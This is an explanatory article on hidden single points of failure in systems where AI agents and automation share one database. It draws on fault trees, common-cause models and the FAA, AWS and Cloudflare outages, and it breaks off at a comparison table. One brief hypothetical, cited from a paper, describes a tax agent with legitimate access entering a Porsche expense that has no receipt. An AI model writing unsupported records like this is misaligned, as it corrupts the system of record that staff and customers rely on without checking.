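# Hidden single points of failure in AI-operated systems that share one database

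## How AI agents come to share one database

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone can make a whole system fail. Engineers usually duplicate such components by adding a second server, power supply or network line. Duplication helps less when an organisation's AI agents all read and change the same records, because the second server holds the same data as the first and the agents often reach it through the same login. One wrong change can then mislead every person and program that relies on those records, while all the machines run normally. The problem is older than AI, and ordinary automation caused several of the best-documented cases. Agents make it more pressing because organisations have begun to let them change records as well as read them.

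### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A program that reads the inbox, looks up the customer and changes the delivery address is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an email for someone to send is not. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties of agents. They run over long periods and accumulate state, they decide when to act without waiting for a request, they pursue goals that people often leave vague or conflicting, and they work among other software, people and agents. Older programs had each of these properties separately, but combining them in one general-purpose system is new.

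The model only produces text. To act, it makes a tool call, which means it outputs the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The program around the model runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Microsoft's documentation for Dynamics 365 describes a set of these tools. Dynamics 365 includes an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which keeps a company's orders, stock, purchases and accounts together. To change a record there, an agent can call `data_find_entity_type` to find the right kind of record, `data_get_entity_metadata` to get its fields, and then `data_update_entities` to make the change. Other tools create and delete records, and some open the forms a clerk would use, fill in the fields and press the buttons.

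An earlier version of the service had 13 tools for specific business functions. During 2026, Microsoft is replacing it with one that lets an agent do nearly anything a human user can do in the application, within the security role that the company assigns to the agent. Agents still cannot use some administrative forms, such as those for managing users and security settings.

An ERP database of this kind is a system of record, which means the organisation treats its contents as the truth about things such as orders, stock and accounts. If it lists 30 pumps in stock, a salesperson sells from those 30 without checking the shelf.

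### What a database does with a write

The write path is the sequence of components a change passes through before it becomes part of the stored data. An agent's write path starts with a tool call, continues through the program that executes the call, and ends inside the database. The manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, describes the steps inside the database in enough detail to trace them.

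When a program logs in, it names the database user it wants to connect as, and the server checks whether it may. According to PostgreSQL's *Client Authentication*, the active user name then determines what the connection can do. That name does not indicate whether a person, a script or an agent is connecting, and all programs that connect as the same user have the same rights.

The database checks an agent's permissions based on its login. PostgreSQL's *Database Roles* describes how a role, which can represent one user or a group, can own tables and grant other roles privileges on them. A role can also belong to another role and use its privileges, so five agents with separate logins could still share one set of permissions. Builders who have agents share a login do so by choice, since the database does not require it.

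Then the database applies its constraints, which are rules about the data that it enforces on every write. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* works through them with a table of products and a table of orders:

- A check constraint can demand a price above zero.
- A not-null constraint can refuse a product without a price.
- A unique constraint can refuse a second product with the same number.
- A foreign key can refuse an order for a product that does not exist.

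The database rejects a write that breaks a rule and raises an error, but someone has to declare each rule beforehand, and it is easy to leave gaps. For example, a check that the price is positive lets a missing price through, because a PostgreSQL check constraint passes when its result is null. Even a complete set of constraints only compares a value with a fixed condition or with other stored values, so it can accept a price of 9 dollars when the correct price is 90.

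Permissions have a similar limit. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Data Environments* that a database can control who has access, but an agent with legitimate access can still corrupt the records. In one of their examples, a tax agent enters a Porsche in the expenses table when there is no receipt for one. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

The last step is the commit, when a database makes a change permanent and visible to others. Programs group related changes into a transaction so that, for example, a transfer between two bank accounts never takes money from one without adding it to the other. According to the PostgreSQL manual, other users see none of the changes in an open transaction, then see all of them at once when it completes. The database then guarantees that the changes will survive a crash, according to PostgreSQL's *COMMIT*.

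Transactions may not protect work that an agent spreads across several tool calls. An agent may read a stock count in one call, spend several seconds on other steps, and write back a new figure in another call. If a second agent changes the count in the meantime, the first agent overwrites that change, which database engineers call a lost update. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracking State Footprints* that the programs that coordinate several agents do not track what each one reads and writes, and that errors of this kind occur even in simple coding tasks.

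A replica is a live copy of a database that automatically receives every change committed to the original. In PostgreSQL, the main server keeps a log of its changes, and each replica continuously applies that log. According to PostgreSQL's *Log-Shipping Standby Servers*, the delay is usually under one second when the main server streams the log directly. A replica can answer read-only queries and take over if the main server fails, so it is good protection against broken hardware. It does not protect against a wrong price, because the replica copies that too.

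A backup, unlike a replica, is a copy of the data as it stood at an earlier time, kept so that an organisation can restore it. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes a method that combines a copy of the database files with the saved log. Restoring takes much longer than switching to a replica, but the backup still has the old price after every replica has the new one, unless someone has used the same login to delete the backup too.

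### Why a write error is worse than a read error

Ang and colleagues describe the data agents of 2026 as still largely read-only. These agents answer questions by querying a database or searching documents. The read-only version of their tax agent gathers financial statements and estimates last quarter's revenue. If the estimate is wrong, one person gets a wrong answer and can ask again. With write access, the same agent reconciles the statements, overwrites earlier filings and submits the return. Each of these steps changes a record and has consequences outside the database, so a mistake is much more serious.

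Someone who asks an agent a question knows that the answer came from an agent, and probably has some idea of what a sensible answer looks like. A wrong record also reaches people who never asked the agent anything. They open the system of record a day later, find a number, and use it without checking, because a system of record is meant to be relied on. *Data Quality Gates for Agentic Write Paths*, a personal blog post published on tianpan.co in April 2026, breaks the difference into persistence (the error outlives the conversation), propagation (other systems copy it and act on it) and delayed detection (a duplicate order may come to light only when a customer complains three days later). The post offers no measurements, but its reasoning follows fairly directly from how a commit works.

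An agent that only reads from a database can still cause harm, because someone may act on its wrong answer. *Data Agents* (2026), a review of agents that work with data, warns that errors can spread silently and grow when one stage of a pipeline feeds the next. The damage depends on whether the wrong value ends up somewhere that others read from, and writing it to a shared database always puts it there.

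People make wrong entries too. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind the work of Ang and colleagues, argued in a May 2026 post that agents' errors are different because today's databases and business software were designed for people who act slowly and with some judgement about context. An agent can make changes across several systems at machine speed before anyone notices the first one.

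### Why builders put everything in one place

Companies shared databases between departments long before they had agents, and ERP systems exist largely for that purpose. Agents give them further reasons to do so, the most obvious being that it reduces integration work. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes company data as scattered across systems with different formats, identities and limits on use. An agent working across those systems has to reconcile conflicting records and handle cases where its update to the customer database succeeds but its comment on the support ticket fails. Five agents that each need four systems also require up to 20 connections, compared with five if they share a single database. Microsoft makes a similar case for its Dynamics tools, which use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, instead of a custom connection for every pairing.

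Builders also want one current version of each fact. MongoDB's *The Shared View That Makes Insurance AI Fast and Safe* (2026) makes this pitch to insurers, whose policy details sit in one system and claims history in another. An agent's own copy of the data gradually diverges from what the staff see, so MongoDB proposes that people and agents read from and write to one shared, current record. MongoDB sells the database that would hold that record, so the post is better evidence of what vendors promote than of how well the approach works. The post also lists as a benefit that a human reviewer judges the agent's recommendation against the same record the agent used. This removes arguments over whose copy is newer, but an error in the record misleads both the agent and the reviewer.

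A single login also saves work, because somebody has to create each login, decide what it may do, store its password safely and replace the password from time to time. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a survey in which 43% of organisations ran agents under a shared or generic service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) presents what appears to be the same survey, carried out with the security company Aembit. Only 18% of respondents based an agent's access on permissions of its own, and 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

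In some recent designs, several agents share one store. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) uses a set-up close to a small company's. It tests agents in a fictional firm that runs on Odoo, an ERP system with sales, stock, manufacturing and purchasing on top of a PostgreSQL database. To pass one of the tasks, an agent has to work out the cheapest way to fill an order and leave behind confirmed sales, manufacturing and purchase orders. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) goes further in one respect, because its agents send each other no messages and coordinate only by writing to shared files. However, its store is a Git repository (a folder of files with a full history of changes) rather than a database. By contrast, *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) spreads 11 agents over six departments, assigns the core business tools by department, and gives each of its eight business services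 a separate database.

It is unclear how common this pattern is in companies. PYMNTS Intelligence (2025) found in October 2025 that 98% of the leaders it surveyed were unwilling to let agents take actions in core systems. In a survey reported by Help Net Security, only 15% of respondents had no agents in production, and more than a third had agents active on data platforms. These results are compatible, because an agent on a data platform may only read data. Neither survey measured how many companies have several agents writing to one database under one login.

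### A parts supplier with five agents

A hypothetical supplier of machine parts, for example, has five AI agents. The sales agent takes orders and promises delivery dates, the stock agent records what enters and leaves the warehouse, the purchasing agent orders from manufacturers, the billing agent sends invoices and pays suppliers' bills, and the support agent answers customers' questions. All five read and write one database using the same login. The company keeps a replica on a second server and backs up the database every night.

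Suppose a delivery of 40 cartons arrives, each containing 12 bearings of the same type. The delivery note gives the quantity as 40 and lists the number per carton in a separate column, but the stock table counts single items. The stock agent reads the note and makes a tool call to add a receipt of 40. The shared login has permission to add it, 40 is a positive whole number, and the bearing exists in the product table, so the write passes every constraint and the database commits a receipt of 40 bearings instead of 480.

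## What counts as a single point of failure, and why some stay hidden

The supplier's database now lists a receipt of 40 bearings, and its replica copies the entry within about a second. Both servers work, the login is valid and every program runs, but anyone who looks up the bearing sees 440 too few. Whether the company has found a single point of failure depends on how it defines system failure, and reliability engineers have a method for defining it.

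### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a particular failure can happen. In the method described in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an analyst picks an undesired event, called the top event, and works backwards to the hardware failures, human errors or software errors that would cause it. These faults are joined by gates. A fault passes up the tree through an AND gate only if all the events under the gate happen, and through an OR gate if any one of them does.

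The analyst then reads off the cut sets. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a help page from a company that makes reliability software, defines a cut set as a set of basic events whose occurrence causes the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any event would mean it was no longer a cut set. A single point of failure is a component whose failure is a minimal cut set by itself. Longer minimal cut sets are less worrying because more events have to occur together, as ReliaSoft's *Minimal Cut Sets* points out.

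One possible top event is "no agent can read the stock table". If the agents can switch to the replica, server failures cause this event only when the main server and the replica both fail, so that minimal cut set has two members. But all five agents use the same login, so there is also a minimal cut set with one member: the login expires, and no agent can read the table even if both servers are working.

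If the top event is instead "the stock table gives a wrong quantity", the event "the stock agent records a wrong quantity" is enough to cause it, because nothing at this company checks the figure against the cartons. The servers are not in this cut set. The same database therefore has some protection against one failure and none against another, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system has a single point of failure without first naming the top event.

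### Unavailable, lost or wrong

For a database, at least three top events need their own trees. The data can be unavailable, meaning that it is intact but nobody can reach it. It can be lost, meaning that the records are gone. Or it can be wrong, meaning that the records are there and readable but do not match the facts. Replicas and backups do different things in each case:

| Failure | Example at the parts supplier | What the replica does | What last night's backup does |
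|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | The main server's power supply burns out | Takes over | Can restore service, but slowly and without today's changes |
| Lost | An agent deletes the price list | Deletes its own copy too, usually within a second | Still holds the price list |
| Wrong | The stock agent records 40 bearings instead of 480 | Copies the 40 | Holds the stock count from before the delivery |

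People usually notice missing data because programs raise errors when they look for a table that is gone. Wrong data doesn't cause these errors, and a backup only helps once somebody has noticed the mistake. If that takes three weeks and the company keeps backups for two, every backup contains the mistake. Restoring an older copy also discards the correct changes made since then.

Comparing the copies with each other won't catch an incorrect write either, because replication delivers the same value to every server. If an agent writes 40, every copy will show 40, however many bearings are in the warehouse. Comparison only reveals faults that make the copies differ, such as a damaged disk on one replica.

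### What a shared cause does to the odds

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail for the same reason. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance as typical causes. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's university slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the study of these failures because they can undo the effect of redundancy.

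A fault tree can include a shared cause explicitly. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* describes how: the analyst replaces each component's failure with an OR gate, whose inputs are the component's own fault and the faults it shares with others. Suppose three replicas have faults of their own, A, B and C, and one possible shared fault, S. The system loses all three replicas if

(A or S) and (B or S) and (C or S),

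which simplifies to

S, or (A and B and C).

The system has two minimal cut sets, one with three members and one containing only S. An analyst who leaves S out of the fault tree sees only the three-member set. In these terms, a hidden single point of failure is a one-member cut set missing from the tree people are using.

The beta-factor model puts numbers on this. It splits a component's failures into a fraction β that comes from a shared cause and a fraction 1 − β that is independent. If each component fails with probability p over some period, the probability that all n of them fail is approximately

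βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Suppose each of three replicas has a 0.01 probability of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, β is 0 and all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or 0.000001. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the shared term is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and the independent term is 0.0095³, which is less than a millionth. The total is about 0.0005, roughly 500 times the probability when failures are independent. The 5% figure is illustrative and doesn't come from a real database.

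| Copies | Independent (β = 0) | 5% shared (β = 0.05) | Fully shared (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 | 0.01 |

If copies fail independently, each extra copy makes a total failure 100 times less likely. But if 5% of failures hit every copy at once (β = 0.05), a third copy lowers the risk only slightly and a fourth barely changes it, so spending money on reducing β would help more than buying another server.

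The last column describes a wrong write. Replication copies it to every server, so β is 1 and the independent term disappears. The probability that every copy is wrong therefore equals the probability of the wrong write, however many copies there are.

PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains that the model assumes a shared cause takes out the whole group at once. This is crude because it ignores partial failures, such as two replicas failing out of three. The assumption may be a poor approximation for overheating servers, but it suits a replicated write rather well, because replication is supposed to send the write to every copy.

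### Where shared causes hide

Architecture diagrams usually show machines and the connections between them, so they make duplicated hardware easy to see but omit most of what the duplicates share, such as a login. A diagram might show the supplier's five agents as separate boxes above two servers, without showing that all five use the same login. One expired password would then stop all five, and an error in the login's permissions would give them all the same excessive rights. This omission is probably common, since so many organisations run agents under shared accounts.

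Configuration is similar, because several servers may read their settings from one file or one internal service. A bad setting then reaches all of them at about the same time, as happened in outages at Amazon and Cloudflare. Duplicated servers also usually run the same software, so they share its defects. In November 2026 a defect in Microsoft's networking gateway servers disrupted Outlook, Teams and other services around the world. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, the defect had been in the software since July. Then a routine switchover in Teams sent extra traffic through the gateway while about 14% of its capacity was out of service for another reason. The servers acted as backups for each other, so when some stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to the rest, which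 had the same defect. This helped the failure spread, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

A shared schema, the definition of a database's tables and columns, is harder to notice because nothing about it breaks. Suppose the schema does not say whether the quantity column in the supplier's stock table counts bearings or cartons. The stock agent could enter the number of cartons and the sales agent could read it as the number of bearings, and the schema would allow both uses. Adding a sixth agent to check the other five would not fix this if it read the same column with the same assumption.

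Several agents may also run on one language model. If that model tends to misread a certain layout of delivery note, the purchasing agent may repeat the stock agent's mistake. The shared model can be easy to overlook because the agents' different job titles and instructions make them look like separate workers.

Finally, a backup can share a point of failure with the database it is meant to protect. If both are in the same storage account, closing the account or deleting its contents removes both. Checking only that a backup exists does not reveal this problem.

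### The FAA outage of January 2023

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a system that distributes Notices to Air Missions, or NOTAMs, which warn pilots about problems such as closed runways and broken navigation aids. On 11 January 2023, a failure in this system led the FAA to stop all departures in the country. The failure involved people and ordinary software, but no AI agent. The case is a useful test of the definition because the FAA had paid for plenty of redundancy.

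Billy Nolen, then the FAA's acting administrator, gave the agency's account to a Senate committee in his *Written Statement* (2023). The NOTAM system had three backup databases, one in Oklahoma City and two in Atlantic City. The service became unreliable late on 10 January, and technicians tried several remedies, including switching to a backup. By early morning the system seemed to be working again, but formatting problems persisted, and managers ordered a rebuild of the databases. With the morning rush approaching, Nolen stopped departures at about 7:15 a.m. and lifted the order at 9:07. The FAA preliminarily found that contractors had unintentionally deleted files while trying to correct the synchronisation between the live database and a backup.

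Federal News Network reported that the deletions replicated immediately to the backup systems and made them unusable too. Two days after the outage, an unnamed source gave Fortune (2023) a slightly different account, in which the backup tried to read the same damaged data. In both accounts, the backup had no good data of its own.

If the top event is "the NOTAM service is down because hardware has failed", and any one of the four databases can keep the service running, the minimal cut set has four members, which makes the design strong against hardware failure. If the top event is instead "the NOTAM service is down because essential files are missing", one deletion on the live database is enough, as long as replication works as intended and copies the deletion to the other three. The single point of failure was therefore the set of files that all four databases shared, which a list of servers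 and their locations would not have revealed.

The FAA told lawmakers in a letter that attempts to restore the deleted files had contributed to the outage, according to Fox Business' *FAA tells lawmakers it made several changes*. If the deletion would have done little harm without those attempts, then the cut set has two members and the strict definition does not apply. It seems more likely that the deletion would have caused serious trouble anyway, since no backup had a clean set of files to switch to and technicians had to repair the files overnight.

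The incident also involved all three kinds of failure. It began with lost files. Then wrong data became a concern, and the FAA (2023) said that morning that it was pausing departures to "validate the integrity of flight and safety information". For airlines it was an outage, with about 1,300 flights cancelled and nearly 10,000 delayed, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by FedScoop. No files were permanently lost, because the FAA recovered them from backup tapes, according to Brewer (2023), the US government's chief records officer, who had asked the agency to account for the deletion. The tapes held an older copy that the deletion could not reach, which the replicas lacked.

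Afterwards the FAA delayed synchronisation with the backup database by an hour and required at least two people to be present during maintenance. In the beta-factor model, the delay lowers β because people can keep a bad change out of the backup if they notice it within the hour. A change that goes unnoticed for longer still reaches the backup. The delay also means that the backup may lack the newest notices when the main database breaks.

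Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, was not satisfied with this. She asked Nolen for a "totally separate backup", arguing that a mistaken change to files would still affect the whole system if the backup servers were on the same network. She seems right about errors that go unnoticed, and the delay does not solve that problem.

A backup prevented disruption when the primary NOTAM system went down again in February 2025, according to AVweb's *Backup NOTAM System Activated*. That is good evidence that the FAA can now survive an outage, but weaker evidence that it can survive a write that damages the data. The agency has since shut down the oldest part of the system and plans to make its new service the single authoritative source for all NOTAMs, as MeriTalk's *FAA Claims Victory in First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul* (2026) reports. Newer software should fail less often, but if every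 pilot and airline relies on one source, it matters more what checks its contents.

### How to find them

The simplest method is dependency tracing. Engineers list everything a component needs to work, then everything those things need, and so on. They do this for each half of a duplicated pair and compare the two lists. For the supplier's two servers, the lists would share the login, the configuration, the schema and the stream of changes. The stream of changes is easy to forget because people think of replication as protection rather than a risk.

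Tracing can find only dependencies that someone has recorded or can discover, and it can show that a second path exists but not that it works. In September 2025, a telecommunications failure stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, an American Airlines executive said the FAA had told the airline that two fibre-optic cables had been cut, affecting both the primary and secondary data paths. The FAA also said that its contractor L3Harris had failed to ensure that the redundancy worked properly. An inventory could have listed both paths correctly without showing whether the backup would work.

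Cut-set analysis is more systematic. Once the fault tree exists, software can list every minimal cut set, and those with a single member deserve attention first. But the analysis misses any failure that the tree leaves out. According to NASA's handbook, a fault tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, not all possible failures. A team that draws a tree for "database unavailable" will never find the 40 bearings, and an analyst who assumes that replicas fail independently has left out the event that matters, which is replicas failing together.

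Failures in which no component breaks are also easy to miss. On 13 November 2026 the FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours because excess traffic had overwhelmed its communications network. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that older equipment became unstable as it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and that the problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that control long-distance air traffic. The FAA found no evidence that AI was involved. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* quotes Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the routers, as saying of the devices, "They did not fail". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but whether or not it is right, a fault tree whose basic events all have the form "router X breaks" would leave out routers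 that follow their settings and flood the network together.

The third method is fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching what happens. A team can switch off the main server, revoke the shared login, or cut off access to the configuration service. A less obvious test is to introduce wrong data. Someone at the supplier could change a receipt from 480 to 40 in a test copy of the database, let the agents run for a day, and check whether any program or person catches the error. If none does, the company has found a single point of failure that switching off servers would not have revealed.

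Fault injection tests how the system behaves, so it can catch a backup that appears in the design but doesn't work. However, it covers only the faults someone thought to inject, under the conditions at the time of the test. A test copy may have less traffic, older data or different permissions than the live system, while testing on the live system could cause the failure the team wants to prevent. Microsoft's gateway defect went undetected for about four months, until heavy traffic coincided with reduced capacity.

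L3Harris (2026), which runs the network for the FAA, traced the flood of messages in the November ground stop to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit. It had missed the incompatibility despite what it called years of exhaustive analysis and testing. That is the contractor's description of its own work, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also said that L3Harris had done the same maintenance thousands of times without trouble. Each type of router could have passed every test on its own, because the fault appeared only when both types ran on the same network.

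## How one unchecked write spread at Amazon and Cloudflare

Programs that work properly on their own can also fail together when they write to the same record. In October 2025, such a failure disrupted much of Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia for more than half a day. A month later, a faulty file stopped most of the traffic through Cloudflare's network. Both outages came from conventional automation, which follows fixed rules, and not from AI agents. They are useful here because both companies published detailed accounts of how the bad write got in and where it spread.

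### Amazon: an old plan replaces a new one

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a database service called DynamoDB. To connect to it in Northern Virginia, a program looks up the name `dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. DNS returns the numeric address of a load balancer, which spreads requests over the servers behind it. Without an address, the program cannot connect, even if every database server is working. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, so AWS relies on automation to keep the DNS records current.

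AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of this automation. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that lists them and sets each one's share of the traffic. The Enactor takes the latest plan and changes the DNS records to match. Three Enactors do this work on the same records, each from a separate group of data centres, so that updates continue if one group fails.

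In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained how the Enactors take turns. Each DNS name has a lock, which an Enactor must hold to change that name's records. Other AWS services keep locks like these in DynamoDB, but a system meant to restore DynamoDB can't depend on it, so the team stored the locks in DNS. An Enactor that fails to get a lock waits and tries again. The wait is normally harmless because only one of the three Enactors needs to make progress.

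Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. Then it works through the DNS names one by one. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind. With the invented plan numbers from Howard's slides, the sequence was roughly this:

1. The first Enactor picks up plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the last plan applied, and gets stuck waiting for locks.
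2. The Planner keeps producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applies plan 145 to every name and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. The first Enactor gets the lock for the main regional name and switches it from plan 145 back to plan 110, without repeating its check.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old, which leaves the regional name with no addresses.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Programs that looked up the name received a normal reply that contained no error message and no addresses.

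Engineers call this kind of mistake a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks that something is true and acts on the result later, when it may no longer be true. The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran, but its result was out of date by the time the Enactor changed the record.

The designers had considered old plans. Howard said that a slightly old plan could replace a newer one without harm because the next update would correct it. The clean-up was safe only if very old plans were no longer in use, and the long delay broke that assumption. The lock worked, and each batch of DNS changes went through only if the Enactor still held it, but an Enactor could hold the lock while its plan was outdated. A conditional write that also compared plan numbers at the moment of the change would probably have prevented the overwrite.

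*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the flaw in a small mathematical model. Software searches the model for any sequence of steps in which the system deletes the plan in use. It finds one when receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up are three separate steps, but none when they form a single uninterruptible step.

Amazon built its own model after the outage. According to Kazuya's transcript, the model showed that the original design was correct but the running code had drifted from it in small details. A review of the design alone could have missed the flaw. Howard said that a unit test might run a million times without hitting the timing that triggers the flaw.

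### Why the automation could not repair the record

The next plan would normally have replaced the empty record quickly, but a rollback feature prevented this. Whenever an Enactor switched a name to a new plan, it also updated a rollback record to point to the plan being replaced, so that operators could return to it. Because that plan had been deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to, and the code could not handle this. AWS had put both changes in one transaction, so the whole update failed, whichever Enactor attempted it.

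*DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!*, a programmer's critique of Amazon's explanation, points out that this step got one sentence in the company's report and twelve seconds in an hour-long talk. It argues that straightforward code would have copied the dead pointer and carried on. The complaint is fair, because Amazon's explanation fits what happened but doesn't tell other engineers what to look for in their own code.

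The engineers had to repair the record by hand, and many of their tools relied on the Enactor working. Hundreds of alarms were going off, and one that pointed directly at the cause got lost among the others. AWS says its engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Some programs had to wait until 2:40 a.m., because the computers that look up addresses store the answers for a while, and they had stored an empty one.

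### Effects on servers and load balancers

By then the fault had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it through a check every few minutes. The check needs DynamoDB, so leases started to expire. Virtual servers already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

The problem continued after DynamoDB came back because so many leases needed renewing at once that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the management servers, and by 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

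New virtual servers then started without working network connections, because another system had a backlog of network settings to send out. That backlog lasted until 10:36 a.m. It also made the load balancers' health checks fail for healthy servers that had not yet received their settings, so the system kept taking these servers out of service and putting them back. EC2 was fully normal at 1:50 p.m., and AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the DNS record was corrected.

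Customers could not open support cases during the first part of the outage either. The support site moved to another region as AWS had planned, and it could bypass the service that supplies account data if that service failed to respond. But the service responded with invalid data, which did not trigger the bypass and led the site to block legitimate customers.

### Why three Enactors gave no protection

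In a fault tree whose top event is "no Enactor can run because of hardware failures", all three Enactors have to fail, so the redundancy works. It doesn't help when the top event is "the regional name has no addresses", because all three write to one record and the latest write counts. An Enactor with an old plan can therefore overwrite the newer plans from the other two.

The extra Enactors made the race possible. A single Enactor would finish one plan before starting the next, so it could not overwrite a newer plan with an older one. With only one, a hardware failure would stop DNS updates for the region, but that may be easier to tolerate than a wrong write. AWS had switched off the automation worldwide by 5:38 a.m., about three hours after restoring the DNS records, and Howard said this was acceptable because DynamoDB rarely needs new capacity urgently. The repaired version was running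 in every region by 28 October.

Each region has its own Planner, Enactors and address records, so customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still reach those copies, although they lagged behind. But AWS runs the same setup everywhere, so every region had the same defect. Howard said the race could have hit any of them at any time.

### Cloudflare: a query returns too many rows

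Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. The model only scores traffic and doesn't choose actions through tools, so it is not an AI agent. It depends on a file that lists its features, the request traits used to calculate the score, of which there were about 60 in November 2025. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network to react quickly to new bots.

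Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change of database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. Some queries ran through a shared system account, and the company was moving them to individual accounts so that one user's bad query would not affect others. As part of this work, it let users see the details of tables in a second database, called `r0`. The program that built the feature file used a query like this one:

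`SELECT name, type FROM system.columns WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'`

The query specified a table but not a database. Before the change, it returned only the columns in the `default` database. Afterwards it also returned the matching columns from `r0`, so the file contained duplicates. A filter on the database name would have excluded them. The trigger was a change meant to reduce the risks of a shared account, which exposed an old assumption that the query would return columns only from `default`.

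The software on Cloudflare's machines reserved memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare says that the bad file exceeded this limit, although it also says that the file doubled in size, which would take it from 60 features to only 120. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, detected that the file was too large, but only after the file had reached the whole network. The code did not handle the resulting error, so the program crashed and visitors saw error pages.

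An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic first showed errors. Finding the cause took much longer. The permission change was reaching the database servers gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on where the query ran. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error, and the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence.

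By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the cause. It stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 it had sent out an older one and most traffic was flowing again. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also recorded errors from about 11:30 and found that they pointed to faults in server processing rather than network connections.

### A crash and a silent zero

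Cloudflare was moving customers from an older proxy to the newer one, so both were in use that day. The older proxy received the same bad file but did not crash, and instead gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had rules to block bots would have blocked many real visitors, according to Cloudflare, while customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

The crash did more damage than the zero scores, but it was much easier to notice. Zero is a plausible score for any single request, so to detect the fault someone has to notice that all the scores are zero or that real visitors have disappeared. If every customer had been on the older proxy, Cloudflare might have taken longer to find the fault.

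The silent failure was still better for programs that did not need the score. At 13:05 Cloudflare reduced the damage by moving two of its own services, for data storage and logins, to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same problem but failed silently. The right behaviour therefore depends on which programs use the value, and the component that reads the file may have no way to determine that.

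Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two places where better code could have avoided the choice between a crash and a false score. The program that read the file could have fallen back on settings known to be valid, and the proxy could have let traffic through when Bot Management failed. In May 2026 Cloudflare said its system would now reject a file it could not read and keep using the previous one. This would stop the November file, but it would not by itself stop a file of normal size with the wrong features, because the system could still read it.

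### Checking internal files like outside input

Cloudflare promised, among other remedies, to treat configuration files from its own systems as it treats input from users. Companies usually check what outsiders submit because it may be malformed or hostile. They often check their own programs' output less carefully, even though a mistake in it can reach more machines. Cloudflare already tested new software on its employees and then on growing groups of customers, but *Code Orange* says that configuration changes went everywhere within seconds. The company has since started releasing configuration changes in stages too.

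It also added a rule that services must check that the systems they depend on are in the expected state. Another outage, before the programme was finished, showed that such a rule is difficult to apply everywhere. Tuber and Trumic's *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* describes a new clean-up task that was supposed to fetch the blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to remove. The task sent the name of the filter, `pending_delete`, but no value. The server treated this as a request for every block, and the task started deleting them all.

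About 1,100 of the 4,306 customer-owned blocks went offline in 50 minutes, before an engineer stopped the task. The task was part of the repair programme and replaced a manual process that Cloudflare considered risky. As in November, a query returned more than its author expected and another program acted on the result. A limit on how many blocks a task can delete in a short time would have helped, and Cloudflare has promised to add one. A format check would not have caught the error, because every block on the list was real.

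### The two outages side by side

| Step | Amazon, October 2025 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
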